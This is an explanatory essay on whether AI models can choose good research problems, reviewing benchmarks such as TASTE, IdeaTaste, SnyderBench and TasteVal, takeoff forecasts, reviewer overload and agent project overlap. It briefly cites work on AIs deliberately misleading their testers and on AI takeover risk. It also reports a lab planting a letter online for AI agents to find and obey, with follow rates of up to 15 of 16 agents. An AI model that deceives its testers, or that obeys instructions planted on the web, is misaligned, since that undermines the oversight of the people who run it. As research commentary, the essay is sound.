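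There is some evidence that Fable 5 has real skill. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats. Fable 5 also scored 62% on the 52 pairs left after removing the four most frequent proposals. The researchers scored about 70% on those pairs, so the gap between the best model and people may be closer to 8 points than 17.

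Baig and colleagues found two main biases. One was that many models were sensitive to the order of the two proposals. Swapping the proposals changed the most affected model's stated probability by about 25 percentage points on average, but Fable 5's by only about 4. The team averaged each model's answers over both orders, but the more sensitive models still tended to be less accurate.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Their instructions, like the researchers', were to judge the research itself, since every proposal answered its question well enough. Fable 5 chose correctly 69% of the time when the two proposals came from different questions, but only 31% of the time when both came from the same question. Most other models also did worse than chance on same-question pairs. Five leading models were an average of 17 points more accurate on these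 pairs when they could not see the question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the models' written explanations fit the pattern. How well a proposal answered the question was the main reason in 42% of the explanations for same-question pairs and 5% of the others.

A solver without taste might well judge a proposal only by how well it answers its question, because the solver is good at providing what someone asks for. But a proposal can answer its question perfectly and still waste four months, because someone has already done the work or because no possible result would change what anyone does.

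Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own. The novelty ratings apparently reflected something the researchers valued, but had little effect on which proposals the models chose. A better prompt might correct that. The disagreement about importance is harder to resolve, partly because the researchers could be wrong.

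Models' judgments of novelty have problems of their own. *IdeaTaste* cites evidence that AI judges disagree with experts about it, and the research institute Ai2 released a benchmark for testing such judges in October 2026, which Wiggers (2026) describes in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*

In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, which they had picked as the best of 40, in the real selection for the fellowship. Nobody noticed that AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, so Baig and colleagues were not reliable judges either.

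### Predicting what a field will publish

Research proposals can be tested against papers published later, without a panel of judges. *IdeaTaste* gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. It then compared these with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. An AI judge checked whether a proposal and a paper shared features such as the problem, approach and research plan, and rarer matches counted for more.

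Researchers do not all publish the same ideas, so the benchmark uses how often the 2026 papers match one another as the baseline for models. On average, the models reached 26% of that baseline for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals brought them only slightly closer to it.

A model can score low on matching human ideas and still propose good ones. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas. But when 11 reviewers rated a sample of proposals and papers without knowing which was which, Llama's proposals got by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100 compared with 49.5 for the papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer human ideas, but its proposals got an overall rating of 46.9 and scored higher than the papers on contribution.

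The reviewers' main complaint was that the AI proposals would probably not work. They rated the proposals' expected success at 50 out of 100, compared with 71 for the papers. Part of this gap may exist because researchers mostly publish approaches that have already worked. In 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, the reviewers also guessed that AI had written the document, which may have affected their ratings.

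*IdeaTaste* concludes that models can mostly identify what to work on but struggle to turn a problem into a concrete approach. In one example, the problem was to speed up language models that use only some of their components at a time and are slowed down by fetching the others from memory. A 2026 paper's solution was to retrain the part of the model that selects components so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI instead proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which components it would need. The same AI did suggest the paper's approach in another proposal, so models can sometimes manage this step.

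The detailed figures, which *IdeaTaste* reports for two models, only partly support this conclusion. Averaged over the four areas and the four ways of prompting the models, DeepSeek's proposals reached about 9% of the human level on problems and 5% on approaches. Llama's reached 26% on problems and 33% on approaches. Both models were therefore far below the human level on problems too, and only DeepSeek was clearly worse at approaches than at problems. Most of the six models are also small or cheap, and stronger models might do better.

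### Predicting what authors want to do next

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) uses the suggestions for future work that appear at the end of many papers. Each of its 80 questions describes a project's goal and results, then offers two possible next steps, one recommended in the project's own paper and one taken from a similar paper. For example, a team has trained an AI agent to search biomedical papers. It could next give the agent tools that scientists use, such as following citations, or let experts approve and redirect the agent's decisions. The team's paper recommended the tools.

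Eight models from 2025 answered each question twice, with the order of the options swapped the second time. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random answers. In 15% to 36% of cases, they chose the alternative both times. They kept most of these choices when Trehan and Chopra reworded the question, and even when asked to predict what the authors would do.

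People did not do much better on this task. In a pilot with ten participants and 23 of the questions, they chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. Each participant saw the options in only one order, so their score is best compared with the models' individual answers. On those, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the authors' direction 76% of the time, and the worst did so less than 60% of the time. The models answered more questions than the participants, so this does not show that Gemini has better taste than people.

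Always choosing the direction whose text was more similar to the project description would have beaten them all. This rule requires no judgment about research, but it gives the authors' answer in 64 of the 80 questions (80%). Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choice as correct, since the alternative is a real suggestion from another team and could be better. Authors may also recommend what suits their own skills or their next grant.

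TastyBench, a benchmark from 2025, scored models by whether they could predict how quickly papers gather citations. This standard has drawn criticism because citations depend heavily on how well known the authors and their laboratory are, and they take years to accumulate. By the time the citation counts are known, newer models may have seen them in training.

### Running every experiment

Kanke tested research proposals by having AI agents carry them out. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and their code. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments to show whether a direction deserved a larger study. It also specified which result would count as a pass, estimated the chance of a pass, and ranked the five. Every model did this once as a single agent and once as a small team of copies. Other AI agents then attempted all the experiments, including those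 ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor for each.

Three AI auditors judged the results. They and two AI judges of novelty considered 194 of 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. About two-thirds of all the experiments extended the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. Models varied a good deal, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposing about two-thirds of the less obvious experiments that went beyond the paper.

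The models were worse at choosing between their own ideas. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment a model wrote down first was the auditors' favourite about as often. Models ranked that experiment top in 47% of cases, so much of their ranking may repeat the order in which they thought of the ideas. That order could reflect some taste if good ideas come to a model first, although the first idea was usually an obvious one.

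Their forecasts were somewhat better than assuming that every experiment had the average chance of passing. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments, forecast about equally well. Reading the code and searching the literature apparently did little to improve the first copy's forecasts.

Whether an experiment passed was also a poor guide to its value. In one case, four agents or teams tested whether a model's own mistakes do more harm than random mistakes of the same size. All four results supported the idea, but one experiment failed because it had required a difference of 8 percentage points, while the others had required 5. Kanke therefore relied mostly on three auditors, which are also AI models. Two of them were among the models tested, and the auditors may share the tested models' blind spots. They also tended to favour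 obvious experiments, and there was no human comparison.

For experiments this small, poor ranking may not matter much. Proposing and running a set of five cost about $15 for a single agent and $24 for a team. At that price, researchers can run all five and judge them afterwards, which they couldn't do with five projects that each take months.

### Better designs, weaker questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) judged research questions and study designs separately. The advisor is James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. For their test, SnyderBench, they gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then proposed 15 studies of cause and effect in American politics.

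Doctoral students and AI graders compared these proposals with short versions of highly cited papers by Snyder, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach people more about something important in American politics if nobody knew the answers yet.

The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, though these may differ in many other ways. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. Nearly all new models from January 2026 onwards beat Snyder's published designs. This fits Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that the best model has more experimental taste than human experts once someone has chosen the problem.

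The comparison of designs may favor the models. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could use methods that became common later. Snyder also had to carry out the studies with real data, whereas a proposal can be written as if the data exist and nothing will go wrong.

The graders mostly rated Snyder's questions as more important than the models'. Hall and Myers are unsure what this means, because the human graders, who were students, did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it, or that there may be no standard of quality for a model to meet. But if the graders had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the comparisons. Either the AI graders produced most of the difference, or the students tended to prefer Snyder's kind of question but disagreed on individual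 cases.

### Is the weakness in the question or the approach?

*IdeaTaste* and SnyderBench seem to contradict each other. *IdeaTaste* finds that models come closer to people on problems than on approaches, while SnyderBench finds that models design studies well but ask weaker questions. The tests differ in several ways that could explain this.

SnyderBench and *IdeaTaste* use different standards. A SnyderBench grader can reward any convincing design, even a new one. *IdeaTaste* rewards an approach only if a 2026 paper used it, and most problems have many reasonable approaches. Even the human papers matched one another on problems 19% to 28% of the time but on approaches only 4% to 7% of the time. A model could therefore propose excellent approaches that rarely match those in the papers.

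SnyderBench also sets a higher bar for questions than *IdeaTaste* does. It compares the models' questions with those behind one outstanding scholar's highly cited papers, while *IdeaTaste* compares them with everything a field published in eight months, including many ordinary papers. A model that asks ordinary questions would do badly on SnyderBench and fairly well on *IdeaTaste*.

The word "approach" also means different things in the two fields. In Snyder's field, it mostly means a way to separate cause from coincidence, and researchers can choose from a well-known set of methods. In machine learning, the approach is often what researchers invent, such as a new way to train part of a model. A model could be good at choosing an established method and still be poor at inventing one. Finally, SnyderBench included models as strong as Fable 5.2, while *IdeaTaste* used mostly small ones.

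Every standard can reward a poor choice or penalise a good one.

| Standard | A poor choice can score well if | A good choice can score badly if |
|---|---|---|
| Expert preference | It appeals to the particular experts on the panel | The experts misread it or undervalue it |
| Later publications | It follows the crowd | Nobody in the field has tried it yet |
| Authors' own plans | It resembles the wording of the paper | Another direction would be better for the field |
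| Citations | It comes from a well-known laboratory | It belongs to a small or slow-moving field |
| Results of experiments | It sets an easy target | It fails in a way that people learn from |

The TASTE benchmark cannot yet show whether models have more trouble judging an alignment proposal's question or its approach. The experienced researchers who rated the proposals scored the two separately, but Baig and colleagues built the answer key from the overall scores. The results show that current models cannot reliably replace an experienced researcher's judgment of a proposal. The results are weaker evidence that models have worse taste than researchers, because the researchers agreed so little before they talked to each other.

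### Questions that nobody has asked yet

None of these tests measures whether a model can pose a new question that later proves important. In TASTE and the study by Trehan and Chopra, models only choose between options that someone has already written. The other tests ask for new proposals, but they give the model a paper, a research area or examples of a scholar's work to start from, and they assess the proposals within months at most.

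These studies also do not test whether a model can make a vague worry precise without losing what mattered. Baig and colleagues had a model write research questions, but it worked from a researcher's finished proposal.

Quick assessments are least reliable for unusual ideas. Merkle's early proposal for public-key cryptography would probably have done badly by most of these standards in 1974. Judging a question by what it leads to takes much longer. Gilmer and colleagues' critique of the pixel problem took almost five years to appear, and researchers who had to wait that long to find out whether a model's questions were good would have replaced the model by then.

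## Is the gap between solving and choosing likely to last?

AI models that choose research problems poorly today might choose them well in two years. Nobody has tracked problem selection for long enough to see a trend, but Jaffe and Sherburn have measured experimental taste, a closely related skill, in models released between 2023 and 2026.

### How TasteVal measures experimental taste

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) contains eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or protecting a model against adversarial prompts. The model under test, the Researcher, designs the experiments, and a separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them on one graphics processor. A run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total.

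Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The compute multiplier compares how much computing two Researchers need to reach the same score. Since two runs rarely end with equal scores, Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of the weaker run. They count the weaker run as having needed all 40 hours, and look up when the stronger run first reached that score. For example:

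- The expert finishes with a score of 1.0, which the model passed after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2.
- The model finishes with 0.6, which the expert passed after 10 hours. The model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and problems with a geometric mean, so these two results would give √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71. For models far from expert level, they add a step, comparing the model with another of similar age and then converting the result.

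The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since.

Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Opus 5.5 beat the experts' final scores by only about 14%. The two measures can differ this much because progress usually slows late in a run. A model that finishes slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore describes how much sooner the model gets to a good answer rather than how much better its final answer is.

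The results also vary between problems, often by orders of magnitude. Because there are only eight problems, Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Models made this progress without inventing much. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions by how new their methods were. It classed many as tuning a known recipe, combining known parts or modifying one of those parts, but none as inventing a part that did not exist in the literature. It also found no inventions among roughly 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. However, none of the human experts' final submissions met that standard either, so perhaps the problems didn't require invention.

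TasteVal also gives the Researcher a reliable score to improve, which real research often lacks. In four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and all scores from the model. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems. The experts still had the scoring rule, so these figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people working under the same conditions.

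Without a scoring rule, a model has to decide what to measure, which is a small part of problem posing. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that might resemble the hidden test data, while Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those results often predicted the real score poorly. Yet both models' multipliers fell by roughly half without the scoring rule. So this small experiment gives no sign that models are improving more slowly at research without a score than at research with one.

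Even the best models made some basic mistakes in interpreting results. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily mistake random variation for a real improvement.

TasteVal also does not measure problem selection, so a model with a high multiplier could still be poor at deciding which problems deserve experiments.

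### Forecasts that use taste as a multiplier

How quickly AI acquires taste has a large effect on some forecasts of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model that predicts when AI will automate coding, then all of AI research, and finally reach superintelligence. Research taste in this model includes setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model multiplies taste by the rate at which a company can run experiments:

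research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour and computing power. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding help less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste still helps because the company learns more from each experiment. In the model's default settings, a one-in-a-thousand researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

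The model allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last. Suppose each doubling improves the AI's taste by a factor of 1.5, but the next doubling requires 1.4 times as much research effort because the easy ideas are gone. The next doubling then takes 1.4/1.5, or 93%, as long as the previous one. If taste improved by a factor of only 1.3, the next doubling would take 8% longer unless something else improved.

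Daniel Kokotajlo, one of this model's developers, assumed a slower rate of improvement than Jaffe and Sherburn measured. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran the model with their measured rate, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that taste helps as much in frontier research, with its much larger experiments, as it does on TasteVal's small problems. It also assumes that the skills TasteVal leaves out, including problem selection, improve as fast as the ones it measures. Because of that last assumption, the calculation can't be used as evidence that the gap between solving and choosing will close.

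One of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments suggests that parts of taste can improve at different rates. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best predictions closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of that gap until October 2030, even though their compute multipliers have been doubling every few months.

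Continued dependence on people would also limit how far AI research could accelerate by itself. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an economic model of AI that improves its own algorithms. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the range that economists consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

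The AI Futures Model replaces an earlier model behind *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025. The newer model initially predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier one did, largely because it predicts less acceleration from partial automation of AI research. But its developers acknowledge that many of its settings are guesses. It also represents taste as a single quantity, so it cannot easily describe an AI that designs excellent experiments on badly chosen problems.

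### Would the model have avoided a wrong turn?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of a kind of judgment that lies between designing an experiment and choosing a problem. The test used 129 moments from Anthropic researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. At each one, the researchers had taken a detour while investigating an open-ended question, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic gave other models the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the person's was better.

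Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the person's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. A short post by Anthropic makes the improvement look much larger by comparing the 64% with 22% for a model from 2024.

The 64% does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good researchers who each get one decision in five wrong, independently of each other. Ben will have done better on about 80% of the decisions Ana got wrong. A model could therefore score 64% on such moments and still have worse judgment than the researchers.

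Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases. If all decisions resembled one of these two groups, and a fifth were wrong turns, Mythos Preview would have the better suggestion about 29% of the time. It would beat the researchers on average only if more than two-thirds of all decisions were wrong turns. The real figure could be quite different, since many decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong.

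Hindsight can bias the judge in both directions. When the judge knows a person's choice led to a detour, almost any other suggestion may look better, even one that would have led to a longer detour. When it knows the choice worked, it may undervalue untried alternatives. It may also favour a suggestion that resembles the eventual solution, even if there was no good reason to try it at the time. The judge is also a Claude model, so it could share the tested models' preferences.

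These problems affect the comparison between models less, because every model faced the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence of improvement than the 64% is of skill. It is still modest evidence, since 13 points is only about twice the standard error for two independent samples of this size. The test also begins after someone has chosen what to investigate. Anthropic wrote in its post that it is not yet clear whether Claude can choose the right problems to work on.

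### Learning from citations and journals

Developers could train models directly to choose better problems. The main difficulty is finding enough examples of good and bad choices. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to find them. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and year, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained a model to reason about each pair's titles and abstracts and choose a paper, rewarding it when it chose the more cited one.

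This training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% scored by GPT-5.4, a much larger model. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper after the team swapped the order of the two papers. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. It also became better at predicting which papers had higher review scores or more attention online.

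Tong and colleagues then trained another model to propose ideas that build on a given paper. The model wrote several ideas, a citation-trained judge compared each with all the others, and the model's reward for an idea was the share of comparisons it won. Three AI judges preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. When the team trained the model using a judge that had not learned from citations, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the training method rather than from what the judge had learned from citations. Nobody tested the ideas by carrying them out.

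Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on journal decisions instead. They reduced published papers to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, and asked which of four journal tiers had published each one. In management research, their best model identified the correct tier 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was correct 41.6% of the time, and 11 leading AI models averaged 31.1%.

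The leading AI models look much better when they are asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier. On that task, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, and a model trained on journal decisions reached 84.3%. So GPT-5.2 could already tell fairly well which of two ideas the field would prefer. It mostly had trouble judging where journals draw the line between tiers, which matters little to a team choosing the better of two projects.

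The comparison with the editors also needs care, because the trained model had seen thousands of examples of where papers ended up and was scored on predicting just that. An editor who disagreed with a journal's decision would be marked wrong, even if the editor's judgment of the idea was better than the journal's.

### Importance or popularity?

Both training signals reflect more than importance. A paper can be cited because it solves an important problem, but also because it is in a fashionable area or offers an easy-to-use benchmark. When Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same researcher or, separately, papers on similar topics, the improvement remained. This makes it less likely that their model simply learned to recognise famous researchers or popular topics. But the same training also made it better at predicting online attention, which is close to a direct measure of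 popularity. In one example, the model explicitly considered a paper's "citation momentum" when predicting which paper would be cited more.

The research on tiny pixel changes shows how this could go wrong. A model that had learned to predict citations would probably have rated the problem very highly. The prediction would have been correct, but the rating would not have reflected how little of the work was relevant to real security.

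Gong and colleagues point out that journal decisions arrive much sooner than citations but may reward incremental work and a field's dominant approach. A model that had learned from journal decisions in the 1970s might have rejected Merkle's early work on public-key cryptography for the same reason the reviewer did.

A model that has learned what a community likes could still be useful for removing obviously weak proposals, which would leave people more time for the rest. It would be most dangerous when a whole field is wrong about what matters, because it would then confidently recommend more work on the wrong problems.

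### Why selection might catch up, or might not

There is a good case that taste will follow from general ability. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier rises with a broad index of AI capabilities. It also rises when a model reasons for longer, from 0.58 to 1.29 for Opus 5.0. These gains came even though AI companies may not yet have trained their models specifically for experimental taste. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that there should be a lot of room to improve research taste step by step.

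But more reasoning doesn't help with every kind of judgment. When Gong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in eight social sciences, it placed pitches in the right tier 31.2% of the time with extensive reasoning and 32.3% without it. People who do this well may rely on many past examples that they could not easily turn into an argument. If choosing problems is similar, models will need the right feedback as well as greater intelligence.

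That feedback is scarce in alignment. *You can't skip exploration* describes taste as a feel for how valuable new information will be, which people can learn only by trying things and seeing what they find out. A model working on a TasteVal problem typically gets results from more than 20 experiments in a single run, but a team that chooses an alignment problem may wait years for one result and may disagree about what it means. TASTE, the benchmark of researchers' preferences between alignment proposals, has 92 usable comparisons, while the citation data has more than 7,000 times as many.

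Models might instead learn taste in fields with better records and apply it to alignment. Tong and colleagues tested this by training a model only on computer science papers. Its accuracy on physics papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% when the training included physics, so about two-fifths of the improvement carried over. That is encouraging, but the model could have learned what scientists find interesting, which might not help it recognise an important question about deceptive AI.

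What a model learns can also go out of date. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and another on more recent papers, then tested both on papers published after June 2025. The model trained on older papers was 46.7% accurate, and the one trained on newer papers was 58.3% accurate. Good choices in alignment may go out of date even faster, since each generation of AI models can make some problems irrelevant and create new ones.

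The gap will therefore probably close unevenly. It has already narrowed or disappeared for experiments with a clear score, and it may soon close for small projects that a model can try and learn from within days. It seems most likely to last for choosing between whole directions in alignment, because more computing power does little to shorten the wait for evidence.

Even there, the gap might not last long. Suppose problem selection could be measured in the same way as experimental taste, and today's best models scored 0.12, as Opus 4.5 did on TasteVal. They would need about three doublings to reach expert level. That would take nine months at the rate experimental taste has recently improved, or about three and a half years at the rate before December 2025. The critique of the pixel problem took longer than either, almost five years, to appear, so models might become good at choosing alignment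 problems before anyone could show that they had.

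## What goes wrong when fast solvers get poor problems, and what helps?

Until someone can show that models choose problems well, people will decide what fast solvers work on, and they will sometimes choose badly. Researchers wrote thousands of papers on tiny pixel changes even without AI agents. A fast solver would make each such paper quicker to produce, but it would also produce many more for people to read.

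### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mostly on theory, argued in "The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It" (December 2024) that most of the field works on problems because they are easier, even though solving them won't solve alignment. Newcomers who work on the hardest questions tend to get stuck, then leave or switch to something easier. Those who start with easier problems have results to show, so they attract funding and new colleagues, who pick similar problems. Wentworth thinks people also avoid the hard parts and persuade themselves that the easier work matters more than it does.

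A fast solver would make this worse. Suppose an easy project takes ten weeks, 90% of it solving, and a hard one takes fifty weeks, 30% of it solving. A team that chooses the hard project gives up five easy ones. If solving gets ten times faster, the easy project takes 1.9 weeks and the hard one 36.5, so the team gives up about 19 easy ones. Anyone who judges researchers by how much they publish will find the hard project even less attractive.

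Some researchers think the easier work is worth doing in large amounts. Commenters on Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* debated this in early 2025. One thought that AIs able to do week-long machine learning tasks on their own, but without any interesting ideas, could plausibly make safety work 5 to 10 times as fast if they were cheap and quick enough. Such an AI would be nearly the solver without taste. Another replied that this might be true of some safety work, but that solving alignment requires a deep understanding of intelligence, and that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the path to it for the claim to hold.

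The 90% figure is about right. If the AI works instantly and nobody has to explain or check anything, it must do 80% of the work to give a fivefold speed-up. If explaining tasks and fixing mistakes takes a tenth of the original time, the AI must do 90% of the work for a fivefold speed-up and all of it for a tenfold one.

The two commenters mostly disagree about whether deep understanding is necessary. The first thinks ordinary experiments can make AIs much less likely to deliberately mislead the people testing them, and guesses that a huge amount of such work, done very well, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The second finds this too optimistic because the safety measures would tend to succeed or fail together. Ten independent measures that each removed a fifth of the remaining risk would bring 50% down to about 5%. But if all ten relied on the same assumption, which had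 a 30% chance of being false, and did nothing if it was, the risk would be about 19%.

Neither commenter has data on how much of the necessary work is ordinary. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes another researcher's move towards the first view. The researcher still thought good ideas were the main bottleneck, but had come to believe that researchers waste a huge amount of thought on getting experimental feedback, work that moderately capable agents could do for them.

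Even if ordinary research is as valuable as the first commenter believes, it could still crowd out the hard questions, because people have to set up and read all of it. A team can limit this by deciding in advance how to use the time that agents save. For example, if agents take over its benchmark work, the team could reserve some of those hours for questions it can't yet hand to an agent, and accept that these will produce fewer papers.

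### Twice as many papers to review

Theoretical computer scientists are already receiving a large volume of AI-assisted work. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665, even though the new rules limit each author to five. The committee has 99 members, so the load rose from about 8 papers per member to 17. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

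The committee's concern is closely related to research taste. AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Someone who writes such a paper probably could not say what the natural next questions are, so other researchers would learn little from meeting them.

Submissions can increase without getting worse. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that works done almost entirely by AI and as good as papers at major conferences are becoming more frequent. Some of the increase may also have come from the hardness assumptions that were broken in October, which gave theorists plenty to write about just before the November deadline.

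STOC's main new test is a video in which, according to its *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, why it matters and how the proof works. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. They do not have to watch the videos, and watching all 1,665 would take about 700 hours.

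The rule discourages people from submitting papers that nobody understands. But it could also penalise good researchers who explain things badly. Someone could also learn to present an AI's proof without being able to choose the next problem. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the rule works.

Alignment has fewer reviewers to spare. *How to do alignment research at scale* estimates that the field has a few thousand researchers, of whom perhaps 30 are highly productive, and says their attention is what limits automated research. Reading reports from 100 agents, at an hour each, would take one of them two and a half working weeks. The essay describes fab, a tool meant to shorten the reading. The researcher writes a "research contract" specifying the question, and every agent returns its results, code, logs and a report in the same format. The first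 few trials, with only three agents each, were "just okay".

AI can take over part of the checking. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, that wrote 936 papers in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. They checked work reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) also reports that the research was rigorous but that the agents still needed human guidance.

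Such checks can remove false results, but a correct result can still be useless. Suppose 40 of 100 reports contain errors and only five of the rest matter. A perfect error check leaves 60 reports, and a person still has to find the five that matter.

Reports on open-ended questions may be especially slow to judge. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished conference paper and that paper's authors reviewed the result. R&D World reports that each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, and quotes a description of the output as "dense and heavily hedged". Experts thought the question was worth months of work, so a good question alone did not make the answer easy to use.

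### Many agents, the same project

If each agent chooses its own project, much of the work may be duplicated. In *Dear autonomous researcher*, Fantl (2026) reports that when Averroes Labs let 120 leading AI agents each choose an AI safety project, their choices overlapped about as much as an even spread across some 60 projects would produce. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, the overlap fell to what an even spread across about 890 projects would produce.

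A figure larger than the number of agents makes sense if it reflects how often two agents choose the same project. This example assumes that the probability of any two agents doing so is 1 in 60 without the draw and 1 in 890 with it, and that all projects are equally likely. Without the draw, each agent has an 86% chance of sharing its project with at least one other agent, and the 120 agents cover about 52 different projects. With the draw, the chance falls to about 13%, and the agents cover about 112 projects.

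The draw works as follows:

1. Divide the field into 5 to 10 options, with two or three example projects under each.
2. Give each option a weight for how promising its examples look, and ignore how crowded it seems.
3. Pick one option with a real random number generator, because models cannot reliably choose at random by themselves.
4. Divide that option in the same way and draw again, until the result is a single question that an experiment could start to answer.

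The random draw is essential. Agents that listed options and then picked their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents given no help.

The draw also sends agents to projects they consider second-best, and Fantl could not measure how much value this loses. If a second agent on the same project adds nothing, the draw in the example above is worthwhile as long as the drawn projects are on average worth at least 46% as much as the favourites (52/112). The loss is probably small for a solver without taste, because its favourite is not much better than its other options. An agent with excellent judgment would lose more. Duplicates are also useful as a check. Scientific American reports that two teams used the same OpenAI model on the same cryptography problem and each wrote a paper on it, which gives other researchers two proofs to compare.

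Getting agents to use the draw is hard. Averroes Labs published the instructions as a letter for agents to find on the internet, and tried about 50 versions on some 5,300 agents. With a better title, 15 of 16 GPT-6 Astra agents followed the letter, up from 4 of 20. But none of the 221 OpenAI agents doing a literature review opened it. It would be simpler for whoever runs the agents to put the instructions in their prompts. Even then, the draw can only pick from options the agents list, so it can't select an important question that every copy of a model overlooks.

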